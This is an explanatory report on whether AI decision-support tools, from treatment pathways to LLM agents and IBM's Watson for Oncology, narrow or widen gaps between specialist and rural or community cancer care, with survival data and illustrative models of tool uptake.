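# AI Decision Support in Community and Rural Oncology: Does It Narrow or Widen Gaps in Cancer Care?

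## Cancer decisions outside specialist centres, and the tools offered to help

Decision support in oncology is software that suggests or checks a diagnosis or treatment plan, while a clinician makes the final decision. Developers often intend it for doctors who treat cancer without specialists at hand. Many of these doctors work in community oncology, which is cancer care in local practices and general hospitals rather than academic or specialist centres. Others are general surgeons, internists or family doctors in places with no oncologist. The newest tools use large language models (LLMs), AI systems that learn from large amounts of text and answer questions in ordinary language. Because such software is cheap to copy, it could bring expert advice to places that never had it. Leading cancer centres can use it too, and they have more money and staff to do so.

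### What a tumour board does

Specialist centres take their harder decisions in a tumour board, or multidisciplinary team, where surgeons, medical and radiation oncologists, radiologists and pathologists agree a treatment plan for each patient. *Lung Multidisciplinary Team Decision-Making Challenges in Perioperative NSCLC* (Cortinovis, Canova and colleagues, 2026) describes one in Monza, Italy. It meets weekly and needs at least one member from each of those five specialties and at least one lung physician. When the members cannot agree, they usually postpone the case, order more tests and discuss it again.

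A scan of a hypothetical patient shows a mass in one lung and enlarged lymph nodes in the middle of her chest. A pathologist examines a biopsy and identifies adenocarcinoma, a common form of non-small cell lung cancer. A radiologist looks for spread on a PET-CT scan and a brain scan. Enlarged nodes are sometimes only inflamed, so a lung physician passes an ultrasound probe into her airways and draws cells from the nodes with a needle. Several groups of nodes contain cancer, but it has not spread beyond the chest. She has stage III disease, where small differences in staging can decide whether doctors aim for a cure or only for relief.

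Now the board has to settle what to do.

- The thoracic surgeon judges whether the tumour is resectable, meaning that an operation could remove all of it. One group of small affected nodes may still allow surgery. Bulky nodes, or many affected groups, usually rule it out.
- The lung physician helps judge whether she is operable, meaning that her heart and lungs could stand the operation. A patient can have a resectable tumour and still be inoperable.
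- The pathologist reports the tumour's molecular profile. Patients with changes in the genes EGFR or ALK gain little from immunotherapy around surgery and may do better on drugs that target the change, so the board needs this result before treatment starts.
- The radiation oncologist judges whether radiotherapy, given with chemotherapy, could control the disease without an operation.
- The medical oncologist chooses the drugs and their order. She might have chemotherapy and immunotherapy before surgery. Or she might have chemotherapy with radiotherapy, then up to a year of the immunotherapy drug durvalumab.

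Even specialists can disagree about how to treat the same patient. In *Multidisciplinary Decision-Making and Integrated Strategies in Stage III Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer*, Borghetti, Vitiello and colleagues (2026) describe a meeting where 85 Italian lung cancer specialists formed eight mixed groups and worked through the same cases. For a woman with stage III adenocarcinoma in several groups of lymph nodes, five groups chose drugs followed by surgery, two chose chemotherapy with radiotherapy and without surgery, and one chose immediate surgery. *Discrepancies in regional lung cancer multidisciplinary team decisions can be reduced* reports that Danish lung tumour boards disagreed on staging or the aim of treatment in 16 of 60 invented cases. A tumour board's plan is therefore a considered judgement, and in borderline cases another good board might have reached a different one.

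The plan also changes during treatment. Of 23 patients in Monza who had drug treatment before a possible operation, six never had the operation. In three, reassessment showed that the tumour could not be removed surgically, in two the cancer grew during treatment, and in one the drugs were too toxic.

Tumor boards probably help patients, though most of the evidence is observational. The overview *Tumor boards and multidisciplinary cancer treatment* (2026) cites a study in which a weekly thoracic board changed the plan in 40% of lung cancer cases. It also cites a pooled analysis of 20 studies in which lung cancer patients whose cases went to a board had a 37% lower hazard of death. Some of that difference may come from which patients doctors choose to present. In Scotland, a study of 13,722 women linked the introduction of multidisciplinary care to an 18% fall in breast cancer deaths, and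 outcomes varied less from hospital to hospital.

### Who decides elsewhere

In a US community practice, a medical oncologist who treats many kinds of cancer usually makes the decision. Karadakic and colleagues counted an oncologist as a subspecialist if more than 80% of the chemotherapy episodes they managed were for a single category of cancer. By that measure, subspecialists managed 18% of episodes in 2020 among patients in traditional Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for older people, up from 9% in 2008. The ASCO Post's *Subspecialization in Oncology Is Increasing* reports that the share was 27.6% in the richest counties and 8.8% in the poorest. Generalists therefore managed most episodes even in the richest counties, and about 91% in the poorest.

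Small rural hospitals have less specialist cover. In *Availability of cancer care services and the organization of care delivery*, Moscovice, Parsons and colleagues (2023) surveyed 135 US critical access hospitals, which have at most 25 beds and are typically at least 35 miles from the next hospital. Only 12% employed an oncologist. Among the 61 that offered some cancer treatment, 38% relied at least partly on a visiting oncologist and 28% on one who joined by video or phone, while 67% involved local physicians and surgeons. Just over a fifth of all 135 hospitals had staff who joined a tumour board or cancer committee. The woman with lung cancer might see a family doctor, then a general surgeon, then a visiting oncologist, without ever seeing a thoracic surgeon.

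In many low-income countries, the doctor in charge may not be an oncologist. *Leveraging virtual communities of practice for cancer control in Africa* cites a review that found roughly one clinical oncologist for every 370 cancer patients worldwide and one for every 10,000 in Africa, with none in some African countries. *Health Care Professional Adherence to Breast Cancer Management Guidelines in Nigeria* reports an average of 6.4 clinical oncologists per country in sub-Saharan Africa. In Nigeria, other clinicians also treat breast cancer, and the study found that they were less likely than oncologists to consult guidelines. Some health systems plan for this through task sharing, in which non-specialists take on part of the care under a specialist's oversight.

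### Oncologists, distance and death rates

The US has more oncologists than it did a decade ago, but the growth has been in urban areas. Zheng (2026), in *Declining rural oncologist supply in the United States*, counted 11,352 oncologists in 2014 and 14,272 in 2025, while the share in rural practice fell from 11.1% to 8.0%. Rural areas now have 5.5 oncologists per 100,000 people aged 55 or over, compared with 13.1 in urban areas. Only 2.3% of rural oncologists work at an academic medical centre, compared with 24.2% of those in urban areas.

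These counts overstate the shortage somewhat, because Zheng's data classify a city oncologist who holds a weekly rural clinic as urban. The effect could be large. In *Comparison of US Oncologist Rurality by Practice Setting and Patients Served*, 989 cancer physicians with a metropolitan address had mostly rural patients, while only 529 with a rural address did. Counting counties also makes access look worse than it is for most patients. Only 45% of US counties had a practising oncologist in 2024, but 89% of people aged 55 or over lived in those counties, according to The ASCO Post's *State of the Hematology and Medical Oncologist Workforce in the United States*. The shortage is still expected to worsen. The US Health Resources and Services Administration projects that by 2037 there will be enough oncologists to meet just 29% of rural demand, a figure the workforce researcher Kelsey Kirkwood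 cites in CancerNetwork's *As late career oncologists retire, who will fill the geographic gaps*.

Patients who lack nearby doctors travel for care. *Impact of Travel Burden on Timeliness of Care and Overall Survival* reports that, in a US database of 283,166 people with breast cancer, more than 80% of those outside metropolitan areas travelled over 20 miles to their treating hospital, while most metropolitan patients travelled less. In Alberta, Canada, where all four PET-CT facilities are in two cities, the median trip for a scan was 16 km for urban patients and 148 km for rural ones, according to *Travel Distance and Its Impact on Wait Time*. Some patients in Canada's far north fly 1,200 miles for treatment.

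Rural Americans also die of cancer more often. Rural Health Information Hub's *Cancer Prevention and Treatment in Rural Areas Overview* gives age-adjusted rates, which remove the effect of an older population:

| Per 100,000 people a year | Nonmetropolitan | Metropolitan | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| New cancers, 2019–2023 | 466.6 | 450.9 | 3% |
| Cancer deaths, 2020–2024 | 165.0 | 139.4 | 18% |
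| Lung cancer deaths, 2020–2024 | 39.0 | 28.6 | 36% |

Cancer deaths differ far more between rural and urban areas than new cases do. Treatment doesn't explain all of that gap, because rural areas have more lung cancer, which kills a larger share of its patients than most cancers do. Around 1970, big cities had the highest cancer death rates. The ranking reversed in the 1990s for men and in the early 2000s for women, and the gap has kept growing, according to the American Cancer Society (2026), which names limited access to care, less screening, poverty and smoking as the main drivers.

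The differences between countries are even larger. Five years after a breast cancer diagnosis, 87% of women in high-income countries are alive, compared with about 42% in low-income countries, according to a World Health Organization report co-written by its cancer agency, IARC (2026).

### Why the knowledge burden grows

The National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN), an alliance of US cancer centres, publishes the 88 guidelines that most American oncologists follow. Several may change more than once a year, and the one for non-small cell lung cancer had reached its eighth version of 2025 by late September. For advanced disease, it recommends testing for more than 14 biomarkers, molecular features of the tumour that can point to a particular drug. OncLive's *From Overload to Insight* (2025) reports these figures from a talk by Brian Mulherin, medical director of the American Oncology Network,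 who called community oncologists "uniquely vulnerable" to the volume of new knowledge.

Molecular subtypes account for much of what oncologists must keep up with. Doctors once treated most lung adenocarcinomas alike, but tumours with an EGFR mutation, an ALK rearrangement or a RET fusion now each call for a different drug, and trials keep extending the use of those drugs from advanced disease to earlier stages. An oncologist who sees only lung cancer has one or two guidelines to follow, while a generalist has dozens and may see a given subtype only once in several years.

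### The kinds of decision support

Treatment pathways are the oldest and simplest kind of decision-support tool. A committee of experts writes a decision tree for each cancer. The clinician enters the cancer type, stage, biomarker results and the patient's general fitness, usually from menus, and the software follows the tree to one or a few preferred treatments. Pathways are predictable and easy to check, but they are of little help when a patient does not fit any branch, and the committee has to keep updating them.

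Other systems learn from the choices of specialists at one hospital. The specialists label cases with the treatment they would give, and the software uses those labels to rank options for new patients. The best-known example is IBM's Watson for Oncology, which was trained at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. Clinicians must enter the same kinds of case details that the system was trained on. The advice reflects that hospital's habits, including its assumptions about which drugs a patient can get.

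A doctor can describe a case to a standalone LLM in ordinary language and get a reply in the same form. The LLM needs no menus and no connection to the hospital's records, so a doctor can use one on a phone. But the doctor has to know which details to include. If the summary leaves out kidney function or an EGFR result, the model may not prompt the doctor for it. It also lacks information published after its training data were collected, which is a problem in a field where a guideline can change eight times in a year.

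Retrieval addresses the second weakness by giving the LLM current documents, such as guidelines, to use when it answers. The clinician still has to describe the patient, and someone has to obtain the relevant documents and permission to use them. When Mulherin spoke in September 2025, OpenEvidence, a medical search tool of this general type, used journals and conference proceedings but could not use the NCCN guidelines.

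An agent is an LLM that can take steps by itself. It reads the patient's record, pulls out the stage and test results, calls other tools such as an image classifier or a database of mutations, and drafts a plan. This leaves the clinician with less to type but more to check. The agent needs access to a complete, machine-readable record, and many records are neither complete nor machine-readable. In the interview *How AI Can Improve Cancer Care Access, Quality* (Gallagher and Blakely, 2026), the Tennessee oncologist Johnetta Blakely says that records still reach US practices largely as PDFs and faxes.

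All of these tools rely on tests that someone has already done, and they cannot biopsy a lymph node themselves. Test results are often missing even at good hospitals. In Monza, where a board of six specialties meets weekly, 44 of 101 patients had no gene sequencing result on file.

### Two gaps and two expectations

The decision gap is the difference between specialist centres and community or rural settings in how often clinicians choose a sound treatment plan. The delivered-care gap is the difference in how often patients receive sound treatment.

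A hypothetical example shows how the gap in decisions relates to the gap in delivered care. Suppose specialist centres choose a sound plan for 90 of every 100 patients and carry it out for 81. Rural hospitals choose one for 70 and carry it out for 42, because four in ten of their patients with a sound plan cannot get the drug, machine or transport they need. The decision gap is 20 points and the delivered-care gap is 39. A perfect adviser that raised the rural hospitals' 70 to 90 would close the decision gap. But if four in ten of those patients still could not get the planned treatment, 54 would receive sound care, and the delivered-care gap would be 27 points.

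Optimists expect AI tools to spread scarce expertise. Oncologists take many years to train and most settle in cities, while a program costs little to copy and can be used anywhere. Generalists should also gain more from it than specialists, who already know most of the information it would provide. Blakely hopes AI will simplify the work of short-staffed practices, making it easier for patients to be seen.

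AI tools could instead benefit well-resourced centres first and most, because these centres can pay for the tools, connect them to good records and employ people who can tell when the advice is wrong. Blakely names cost and the difficulty of vetting so many competing products as obstacles even for her own field. Doctors who serve rural, low-income and minority populations have also tended to adopt medical innovations late. Medical Dialogues' *Cancer care from oncology subspecialists has doubled since 2008, reveals research* links this pattern to the uneven spread of subspecialists.

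Blakely thinks AI might expand access and restrict it at the same time, and the history of cancer mortality shows how that could happen. The rural disadvantage was small until national cancer death rates began to fall in the 1990s, according to Fortune (2026). Rural death rates also fell overall after that, but metropolitan rates fell much faster.

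## How much of the rural gap comes from missing expertise

Expert advice on treatment helps only people who already have a diagnosis, so it cannot close the whole rural gap in cancer deaths. According to the Rural Health Information Hub, new lung cancers are 25% more common outside metropolitan areas. If rural areas had the metropolitan ratio of deaths to new cases, their lung cancer death rate would be about 36 per 100,000 people a year instead of 39. The metropolitan rate is 28.6, so roughly two-thirds of the gap exists because lung cancer is more common in rural areas. By the same rough calculation, higher incidence explains about half of the gap for colorectal cancer. Rural women, however, get breast cancer 7% less often than metropolitan women but die of it 9% more often, so the gap in deaths probably comes from late diagnosis, treatment or the women's general health.

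Nobody has directly measured how much of the remaining rural gap comes from doctors choosing the wrong treatment plan. Clinical trials offer a partial test because the protocol sets the plan and leaves the local doctor little to decide.

### Rural and urban patients on the same protocol

The largest comparison of this kind is *Geographic Distribution and Survival Outcomes for Rural Patients With Cancer* (Unger, Moseley and colleagues, 2018), which pooled data from 36,995 patients who joined 44 treatment trials between 1986 and 2012, all run by SWOG, a publicly funded US research network. About 19% of the patients lived in rural counties, the same share as among all Americans with cancer. The researchers sorted patients into 17 groups by type and stage of cancer and compared survival over five years, adjusting for age, race, sex and the main clinical risk factors in each group.

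Rural patients did significantly worse in only one of the 17 groups, women with early breast cancer that lacked hormone receptors. At any given time, these women were dying at 1.27 times the rate of similar urban women (95% confidence interval for the hazard ratio, 1.06 to 1.51). With 17 comparisons at the usual significance threshold, chance alone would produce about one such result. The difference may still be real, because this cancer is especially sensitive to delays in chemotherapy and rural women may wait longer for it. Unger and colleagues also tried every possible dividing line between urban and rural counties, with follow-up from one to ten years. Across 1,360 analyses, they found no general pattern of better or worse survival for rural patients.

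This is good evidence that living in a rural area need not mean dying sooner of the same cancer. It is weaker evidence about the effect of expertise, because a trial provides much more than a treatment plan, which is all an AI adviser would supply. Patients on a trial also get staging tests, drugs and regular follow-up, and they have already managed to reach a hospital that offers all this.

Rural patients who join trials may also be healthier, or have more help with travel, than other rural patients. In *Barriers to Clinical Trial Participation*, which covers nine sites, 6.0% of 1,313 rural breast cancer patients were eligible for an available trial, compared with 18.7% of 945 urban patients. Some of the SWOG groups were small, with only 74 rural patients in the brain tumour group, so a moderate difference could have gone unnoticed. Enrolment ended in 2012, and since then oncologists have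 had to keep up with many more biomarkers and matching drugs.

Poverty had a clearer effect than rurality. In *Persistent Disparity*, a later analysis of 41,109 SWOG patients, Unger, Moseley and colleagues (2021) ranked patients' home areas by income, education, employment and housing. Patients from the most deprived fifth of areas died at a 28% higher rate than those from the most affluent fifth, despite being on the same protocols. Adjusting for insurance, clinical risk and rurality reduced this only to 22%, and the difference appeared in both rural and urban areas. Studies outside trials had found a difference of about 60%, so the team suggested that protocol care might remove half the harm. That comparison is loose because the studies covered different patients and measured deprivation differently, but it suggests that a poor rural patient would remain at a disadvantage even with the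 right initial plan. Later treatment, supportive care and general health could all contribute.

Comparisons within a single cancer centre give similar results. *Access to Care and Healthcare Quality Metrics for Patients* found no significant difference in survival between rural and urban patients with advanced prostate, kidney or bladder cancer. In bladder cancer, though, median survival was 6.5 months for rural patients and 12.7 for urban ones, a large difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Ose, Mark and colleagues, in *Rural–Urban Disparities in Cancer Care*, compared how patients at one centre rated their own health. Rural patients reported similar or better scores for every cancer except colorectal and lung. Both studies include only patients who reached the centre.

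Reaching a specialist centre doesn't always help. *Unique Considerations in Caring for Rural Patients with Rectal Cancer* reviewed 13 studies of treatment outcomes, and five found significantly worse results for rural patients. In one, rural patients who went to urban centres did worse than those treated closer to home. Doctors may have sent the sickest patients to the city, or the travel may have done harm. Another study linked poorer survival to living more than 100 km or an hour from the nearest suitable hospital, but not to rurality itself.

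### Treatment outside trials

Cancer registries include patients who never reach a trial or a major centre. Researchers can use them to estimate how much of the urban-rural survival gap remains after accounting for the treatment each patient received. *Urban-rural residence location and cancer-specific mortality among colorectal, lung and ovarian cancer* (Everatt, Brasiūnienė and colleagues, 2025) did this for 3,478 people in Lithuania, which has universal health care. None had cancer that had spread to distant organs. The table gives the rate of cancer death among rural patients relative to urban ones, and each row adds to the adjustments in the row above.

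| Adjusted for | Lung | Colorectal | Ovarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age, sex and other illnesses | 1.33 | 1.58 | 1.45 |
| Stage at diagnosis | 1.27 | 1.47 | 1.43 |
| Surgery, drugs and radiotherapy | 1.13 | 1.48 | 1.42 |

In lung cancer, the rural excess fell from 33% to 13%, and treatment accounted for 14 of those 20 percentage points. Only 45% of rural lung cancer patients had surgery, compared with 56% of urban ones, and rural patients were also less likely to have chemotherapy. Treatment explained almost none of the gap in colorectal or ovarian cancer, where rural and urban patients had surgery and chemotherapy about equally often. The treatment measure is crude because it records whether a patient had an operation, but not whether it was the right one or how well the surgeon did it. The researchers also had no data on smoking or income, which could explain some of the remaining gap.

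A US study found a pattern that looks more like missing expertise. *Urban-Rural Disparities in Treatment and Outcomes for Colorectal Liver Metastases* (Bryce-Alberti, Stoffel and colleagues, 2026) compared 5,416 rural and 27,225 urban Medicare patients whose bowel cancer had spread only to the liver. Some of these patients can be cured if a surgeon removes or destroys the liver tumours. Rural patients had 11% lower odds of getting this treatment and 14% lower odds of chemotherapy, but 12% higher odds of an operation on the original bowel tumour. One likely explanation is that a local surgeon removed the bowel tumour and nobody referred the patient to a liver specialist, a mistake that a good adviser could catch.

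Even so, more referrals might not have changed overall survival much. Rural patients died at an 8% higher rate than urban ones. Among patients who had survived six months, the difference was 10% after adjusting for chemotherapy and liver treatment. Only about one patient in nine received potentially curative liver treatment, so more referrals could help a few people greatly while barely changing average survival.

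In other cases, the right treatment is so well known that missing expertise is unlikely to explain the gap. Surgery is the standard treatment for stage I lung cancer in patients who are fit enough. *Disparities in Lung Cancer Health Outcomes and Access to Lung Cancer Screening* cites a study of 348,002 US patients that found rural and urban patients were diagnosed at about the same stage. Yet stage I patients in the most rural counties were less likely to have surgery, and their median survival was 12 months shorter. The review suggests that they had more coexisting illnesses, fewer thoracic surgeons nearby and longer journeys to care.

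Studies of whether treatment follows recognised guidelines also have difficulty separating knowledge from access. *Nonadherence to Multimodality Cancer Treatment Guidelines in the United States* found that 91% of 178,005 patients with five types of cancer received treatment that followed guidelines, ranging from 79% for cervical cancer to 97% for cancer of the nasopharynx (the upper throat). *Rural–urban differences in secular trends of locoregional treatment* compared 259 rural and 3,078 urban women with ductal carcinoma in situ, a very early form of breast cancer. Rural women more often had a lumpectomy without radiotherapy, and they were more often treated at small public hospitals with no programme for training doctors.

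Radiotherapy usually means repeated trips over several weeks, and distance alone can put patients off. *Travel, Treatment Choice, and Survival Among Breast Cancer Patients* found that Medicare patients who lived farther from a radiotherapy centre were more likely to have a mastectomy, and less likely to complete radiotherapy if they had a lumpectomy. Patients who went without radiotherapy after a lumpectomy had worse survival. Unger and colleagues cite a similar result for stage III colon cancer, that patients who had to travel 250 miles or more to an oncologist were a third as likely to get chemotherapy after surgery. The oncologists in these cases may well have recommended the right treatment.

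### Specialists who advise from a distance

Programmes that connect specialists to distant clinics come closer to isolating the effect of expertise, because they give the local hospital little besides advice. Duke University's cancer centre in North Carolina extended its molecular tumour board, which reviews the genetic sequencing of patients' tumours and looks for matching drugs or trials, to five rural community sites. Commercial laboratories send the results to a central registry at Duke, where staff review them within a week. The board meets weekly to discuss selected cases and emails its notes to the patient's doctor within 24 hours.

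Kumar, Owen and colleagues (2024), in *Expansion of an Academic Molecular Tumor Board to Enhance Access*, followed the first 151 rural patients. The Duke board identified a matching drug for 42 of them. The drug had US approval for that use in 33 patients and would have been off-label in nine. But 19 of the 42 were already taking the drug, so their local doctors had found it without Duke's help. Of the other 23, seven (about 5% of all the patients reviewed) started it after the review, and some of them might have done so anyway. The study had no comparison group, did not record what each doctor had planned beforehand and did not measure whether patients lived longer.

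How much the board added depended on the drug. Nine patients with colorectal cancer were candidates for a drug that blocks EGFR, but only two were taking it. Two more started after the board's advice. For immunotherapy, local doctors had already identified seven of the nine suitable patients. The board also matched 27 patients to clinical trials, but only one enrolled.

Duke's survey of the local clinicians helps explain both the need for the board and its limits. Of the 20 who replied, 18 called molecular testing very important, but only nine felt comfortable interpreting the results on their own. Asked what stopped patients from getting a matched drug, 60% named cost or insurance, and 70% named distance as a barrier to joining trials. Advice cannot remove either obstacle, and *When actionable genomic findings do not translate into treatment in precision oncology* makes the same point about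 molecular boards in general.

Many recommendations from molecular boards go unused at specialist centres too. In *Molecular Tumor Boards in Malignant Melanoma*, two German cancer centres carried out only 34% of their boards' recommendations, mostly because patients died too soon or because of regulatory obstacles. It would be wrong to attribute all of Duke's shortfall to its rural setting.

Some virtual boards do better. A European board for childhood brain tumours lets doctors in one country consult specialists in others. *One-year follow-up of the new European reference network for pediatric cancers* reports that doctors followed at least part of the board's advice in 18 of 19 cases and all of it in 15. One child became too ill for the recommended treatment, and in another case there was not enough tumour tissue for the recommended second look. The sample is small, and the doctors had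 chosen to ask for help.

Studies of other virtual boards mainly show that the meetings can work. *Establishment of a virtual transborder tumor board for cancer patients* describes 17 online meetings that covered 71 patients from 11 countries in Central and Southeastern Europe. Most of the questions concerned immunotherapy. Amin, Bridgham and colleagues surveyed doctors in a regional US network, who liked their virtual board and thought it improved communication (*Regionalization of Head and Neck Oncology Tumor Boards*). AI-assisted boards are rarer still, and Husain, Mullins and colleagues found only one, a small pilot in Greece (*AI-Enhanced Predictive Analytics to Optimize Tele-Oncology Implementation in Rural Settings*).

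How often a remote board changes a rural doctor's plan is unknown. The 40% figure comes from a weekly thoracic board, which is a different kind of meeting, and plan changes are hard to count. *Practice and Impact of Multidisciplinary Tumor Boards on Patient Management* looked for them in 503 cases and found that most multidisciplinary plans were first made at the meeting, so there was often no earlier plan to change.

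Evidence that boards improve survival is also mixed. *Precision oncology's translation gap* (Byrne and Kolesar, 2026) summarises a meta-analysis of 78 studies of treatment recommended by molecular boards. The treatment lowered the risk of the cancer progressing by 27% to 37%, depending on the type of study. Patients lived significantly longer in the retrospective studies, but the randomised trials showed only a non-significant trend. Even a clear benefit might have come from the drugs rather than the board, since a well-informed oncologist could have prescribed the same ones.

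The retrospective studies are also prone to a bias that can exaggerate the benefit of the boards. In *Impact of molecular tumor board on clinical outcomes*, 82 patients who received the recommended treatment lived a median of 17.7 months, compared with 4.4 months for 47 who did not. A patient has to live long enough to start treatment, so anyone who dies while waiting for the drug is counted as untreated, which lowers that group's median survival. Statisticians call this immortal time bias, and *Time dependent outcomes modeling in a real-world analysis* shows how to reduce it by counting patients as treated only from the day treatment starts.

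Project ECHO tries to teach local clinicians instead of advising on one patient at a time. Sanjeev Arora, a liver specialist in New Mexico, started it in 2003 because patients with hepatitis C were waiting too long to see him. Primary care clinicians presented their patients at regular video meetings and treated them locally with guidance from the specialists. *Piloting the Extension for Community Healthcare Outcomes (ECHO) Pediatric Oncology Telehealth Education* reports that the rural clinics delivered the same level of care as the university clinic.

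This is the best evidence that expertise can be shared over a distance, but hepatitis C is a favourable case because a primary care clinic can prescribe the drugs and monitor the patient. The same clinic cannot remove a lung tumour or give radiotherapy, however well its doctors understand the guidelines.

The evidence from cancer ECHO programmes is thinner. *Development, Implementation, and Evaluation of a Distance Learning and Telementoring Program* reports that 69% of respondents to a small survey in Cameroon said they had applied what they learned about preventing cervical cancer. *An evaluation of an Extension for Community Healthcare Outcomes (ECHO) intervention* found that participants in Indiana were very satisfied, but few primary care doctors took part. *Clinical Impact of Project ECHO in Children With Cancer in Western Kenya* describes individual children. One died after his local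 hospital was slow to recognise a fast-growing lymphoma. In a later case, local clinicians suspected lymphoma and arranged a biopsy before they brought the child to the ECHO meeting. The later case is encouraging, but without a comparison group nobody can tell how many children the programme helped.

### How a useful tool could widen the gap

Even if an AI tool improves decisions, whether it narrows the gap depends on who uses it. The figures below are illustrative and do not come from any study.

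Specialist centres choose a sound plan for 85% of patients and community settings for 70%, so the decision gap is 15 points. The tool corrects 40% of unsound plans when a clinician uses it. If clinicians in both settings use it for every patient, specialist centres correct 6 of their 15 unsound plans per 100 patients and reach 91%. Community settings correct 12 of their 30 and reach 82%. The gap shrinks to 9 points because community settings had more unsound plans to correct.

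Now suppose specialist centres use the tool for 80% of patients and community settings use it for 30%. Specialist centres would gain 4.8 points and community settings 3.6.

| Use in specialist centres | Use in community settings | Sound plans, specialist | Sound plans, community | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 85.0% | 70.0% | 15.0 |
| 100% | 100% | 91.0% | 82.0% | 9.0 |
| 80% | 30% | 89.8% | 73.6% | 16.2 |
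| 80% | 40% | 89.8% | 74.8% | 15.0 |

The break-even point follows from the same sums. If *s* is the share of patients for whom specialist centres use the tool and *c* is the share in community settings, then:

gap = (85 + 6*s*) − (70 + 12*c*) = 15 + 6*s* − 12*c*

The gap narrows only when 12*c* is greater than 6*s*, which means community use must be more than half of specialist use. The tool's correction rate doesn't affect this threshold if it is the same in both places. A higher rate only makes the gap narrow or widen by more. Community patients still benefit when the gap widens, since 73.6% is better than 70%, but they benefit less than patients at specialist centres.

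The threshold of one half comes from the assumption that community settings make twice as many unsound plans as specialist settings. If 90% of specialist plans and 85% of community plans were sound at the start, community use of the tool would have to exceed two-thirds of specialist use for the gap to narrow. The closer the two settings are at the start, the more equal their use has to be.

The correction rate may also differ between settings. A community doctor might leave out a test result that the tool needs, or might not trust good advice. If the tool corrected only 20% of unsound plans in community settings and still 40% in specialist centres, community use would have to exceed specialist use for the gap to narrow. The correction rate could instead be higher in community settings, since generalists' mistakes may be easier to fix. If it were 60% there, the gap would narrow once community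 use exceeded a third of specialist use. The table's rates of 80% specialist use and 30% community use would then narrow the gap slightly, to 14.4 points.

More seriously, the tool could turn sound plans into unsound ones. Doctors with less experience of a particular cancer may be more prone than specialists to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when it is wrong. Suppose specialists catch every error but bad advice spoils 10% of the sound plans in community settings. With universal use, community settings gain 12 points and lose 7, ending with 75% of plans sound. Specialist centres reach 91%, so the gap widens to 16 points. If the tool spoiled more than about 17% of sound plans in community settings, patients there would be better off without it.

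If the AI tool made 10% of sound plans unsound in both settings, the gap would halve to 7.5 points, but partly because care at specialist centres had got worse, with the share of sound plans there falling from 85% to 82.5%.

These calculations also assume that doctors use the tool equally often for sound and unsound plans, but they may use it more when they are unsure. If community doctors used it for 30% of all patients but for 60% of those whose plans were unsound, they would reach 77.2%. The gap would then be 12.6 points, even with specialist centres using the tool for 80% of their patients. This depends on doctors knowing when they need help, and a doctor who has never heard of a new drug may be confident in prescribing an older one.

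The delivered-care gap would shrink less than the decision gap. If specialist centres carry out 90% of their sound plans and rural hospitals 60%, as in the earlier example, universal use of the tool would cut the decision gap by 6 points but the delivered-care gap by only 1.8 points, from 34.5 to 32.7. The delivered-care gap would narrow only if rural hospitals used the tool more than three-quarters as often as specialist centres.

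## Watson for Oncology in hospitals with few or no specialists

IBM made the first large attempt to sell expert cancer advice to hospitals that lacked it. After its Watson computer won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, the company chose health care as the next use for the technology. In 2012 it signed an agreement with Memorial Sloan Kettering to train a version that would recommend cancer treatments.

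IBM argued, much as advocates of AI advice do today, that Watson for Oncology could help where specialists were scarce. When Manipal Hospitals became the first Indian customer, a doctor wrote on IBM's blog that India had one oncologist for every 1,600 cancer patients (*Manipal, First Hospital in India to Adopt IBM Watson*, 2015). Andrew Norden, an oncologist and IBM's deputy health chief, argued that generalists would gain most (*Can AI improve cancer care in remote areas?*, Becker's Hospital Review). A panel of Mexican specialists who tried Watson on 100 cases thought it would be especially useful in remote clinics.

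Many of Watson's best-known customers were large hospitals with their own specialists. Gachon University Gil Medical Center in South Korea sees 50,000 cancer patients a year. Pusan National University Hospital, with about 1,400 beds, adopted Watson while trying to stop local patients from travelling to Seoul for treatment, according to Korea Biomedical Review's *Hospital introduces oncology, genomics for 1st time in Korea*. In China, a local reseller announced a first group of 21 hospitals in 2016 (The Cancer Letter's *21 Hospitals Around China Will Adopt Watson for Oncology*). Healthcare Dive counted 55 customers in 15 countries by June 2017, and a year later IBM put the number at 230 hospitals.

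### How doctors trained the software

Ross and Swetlitz (2017) watched a training session on bladder cancer at Memorial Sloan Kettering for their article in the health news site STAT, *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*. A surgeon, a radiation oncologist and a medical oncologist sat across from five IBM engineers and sorted the possible treatments for each scenario into three groups: green for recommended, orange for consideration and red for not recommended.

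The doctors had to pick a colour even when they had little evidence to go on. In one scenario, the cancer had persisted through six rounds of chemotherapy. The surgeon said that removing the bladder rarely cured such patients, and the radiation oncologist pointed out that not every decision had a randomised trial to support it.

At the customer's hospital, a nurse or doctor entered the patient's details and clicked a button marked "Ask Watson". The software listed treatments by colour and attached relevant journal articles, which it found by searching the literature. The ranking of treatments came from the New York doctors. The software did not learn from how long patients survived on different treatments.

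Users could easily misunderstand this. At Jupiter Medical Center in Florida, one of two US hospitals using the product in 2017, a doctor said he described Watson to patients as "a worldwide consultation". Taewoo Kang, a breast cancer surgeon in Pusan, noticed that the articles attached to Watson's advice did not always fit it. For some patients whose cancer had not reached the lymph nodes, Watson recommended a taxane, a type of chemotherapy he normally reserved for patients whose cancer had spread there. The attached study covered only patients with affected nodes, and the software could not explain why it had recommended the drug.

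In 2018, STAT obtained slides that Norden had presented inside IBM the previous summer. STAT's *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show* (2018) reports that one or two doctors had trained the system for each type of cancer, using invented cases that ranged in number from 106 for ovarian cancer to 635 for lung cancer. Memorial Sloan Kettering replied that invented cases could teach more current treatment than past patients' records, which reflect older standards of care. That is a fair point, but it doesn't address the reliance on so few doctors. Specialists can disagree about the same patient, as the Italian lung cancer groups did, and a system trained by one or two people would hide most of that disagreement.

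Updating the system was also slow. Mark Kris, its lead trainer, said that treatment guidelines for metastatic lung cancer had changed within a week of a conference presentation. Watson's recommendations could not change that quickly because the doctors and engineers first had to add new literature and cases.

### Agreement with tumour boards

IBM and its customers tested Watson mainly by measuring concordance, the share of cases in which its advice agreed with a hospital's tumour board. *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Zhou, Zeng and Li, 2021) pooled nine studies from China, India and South Korea with 2,463 patients. Its main result, 81.5% agreement, comes from eight of the studies, with 1,807 patients, and counts any case in which Watson marked the board's treatment green (recommended) or orange (for consideration). When only green treatments were counted,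 agreement across all nine studies was 52.7%. The lower figure is the better guide for a hospital without specialists, where the doctor has little basis for choosing an orange option over a green one.

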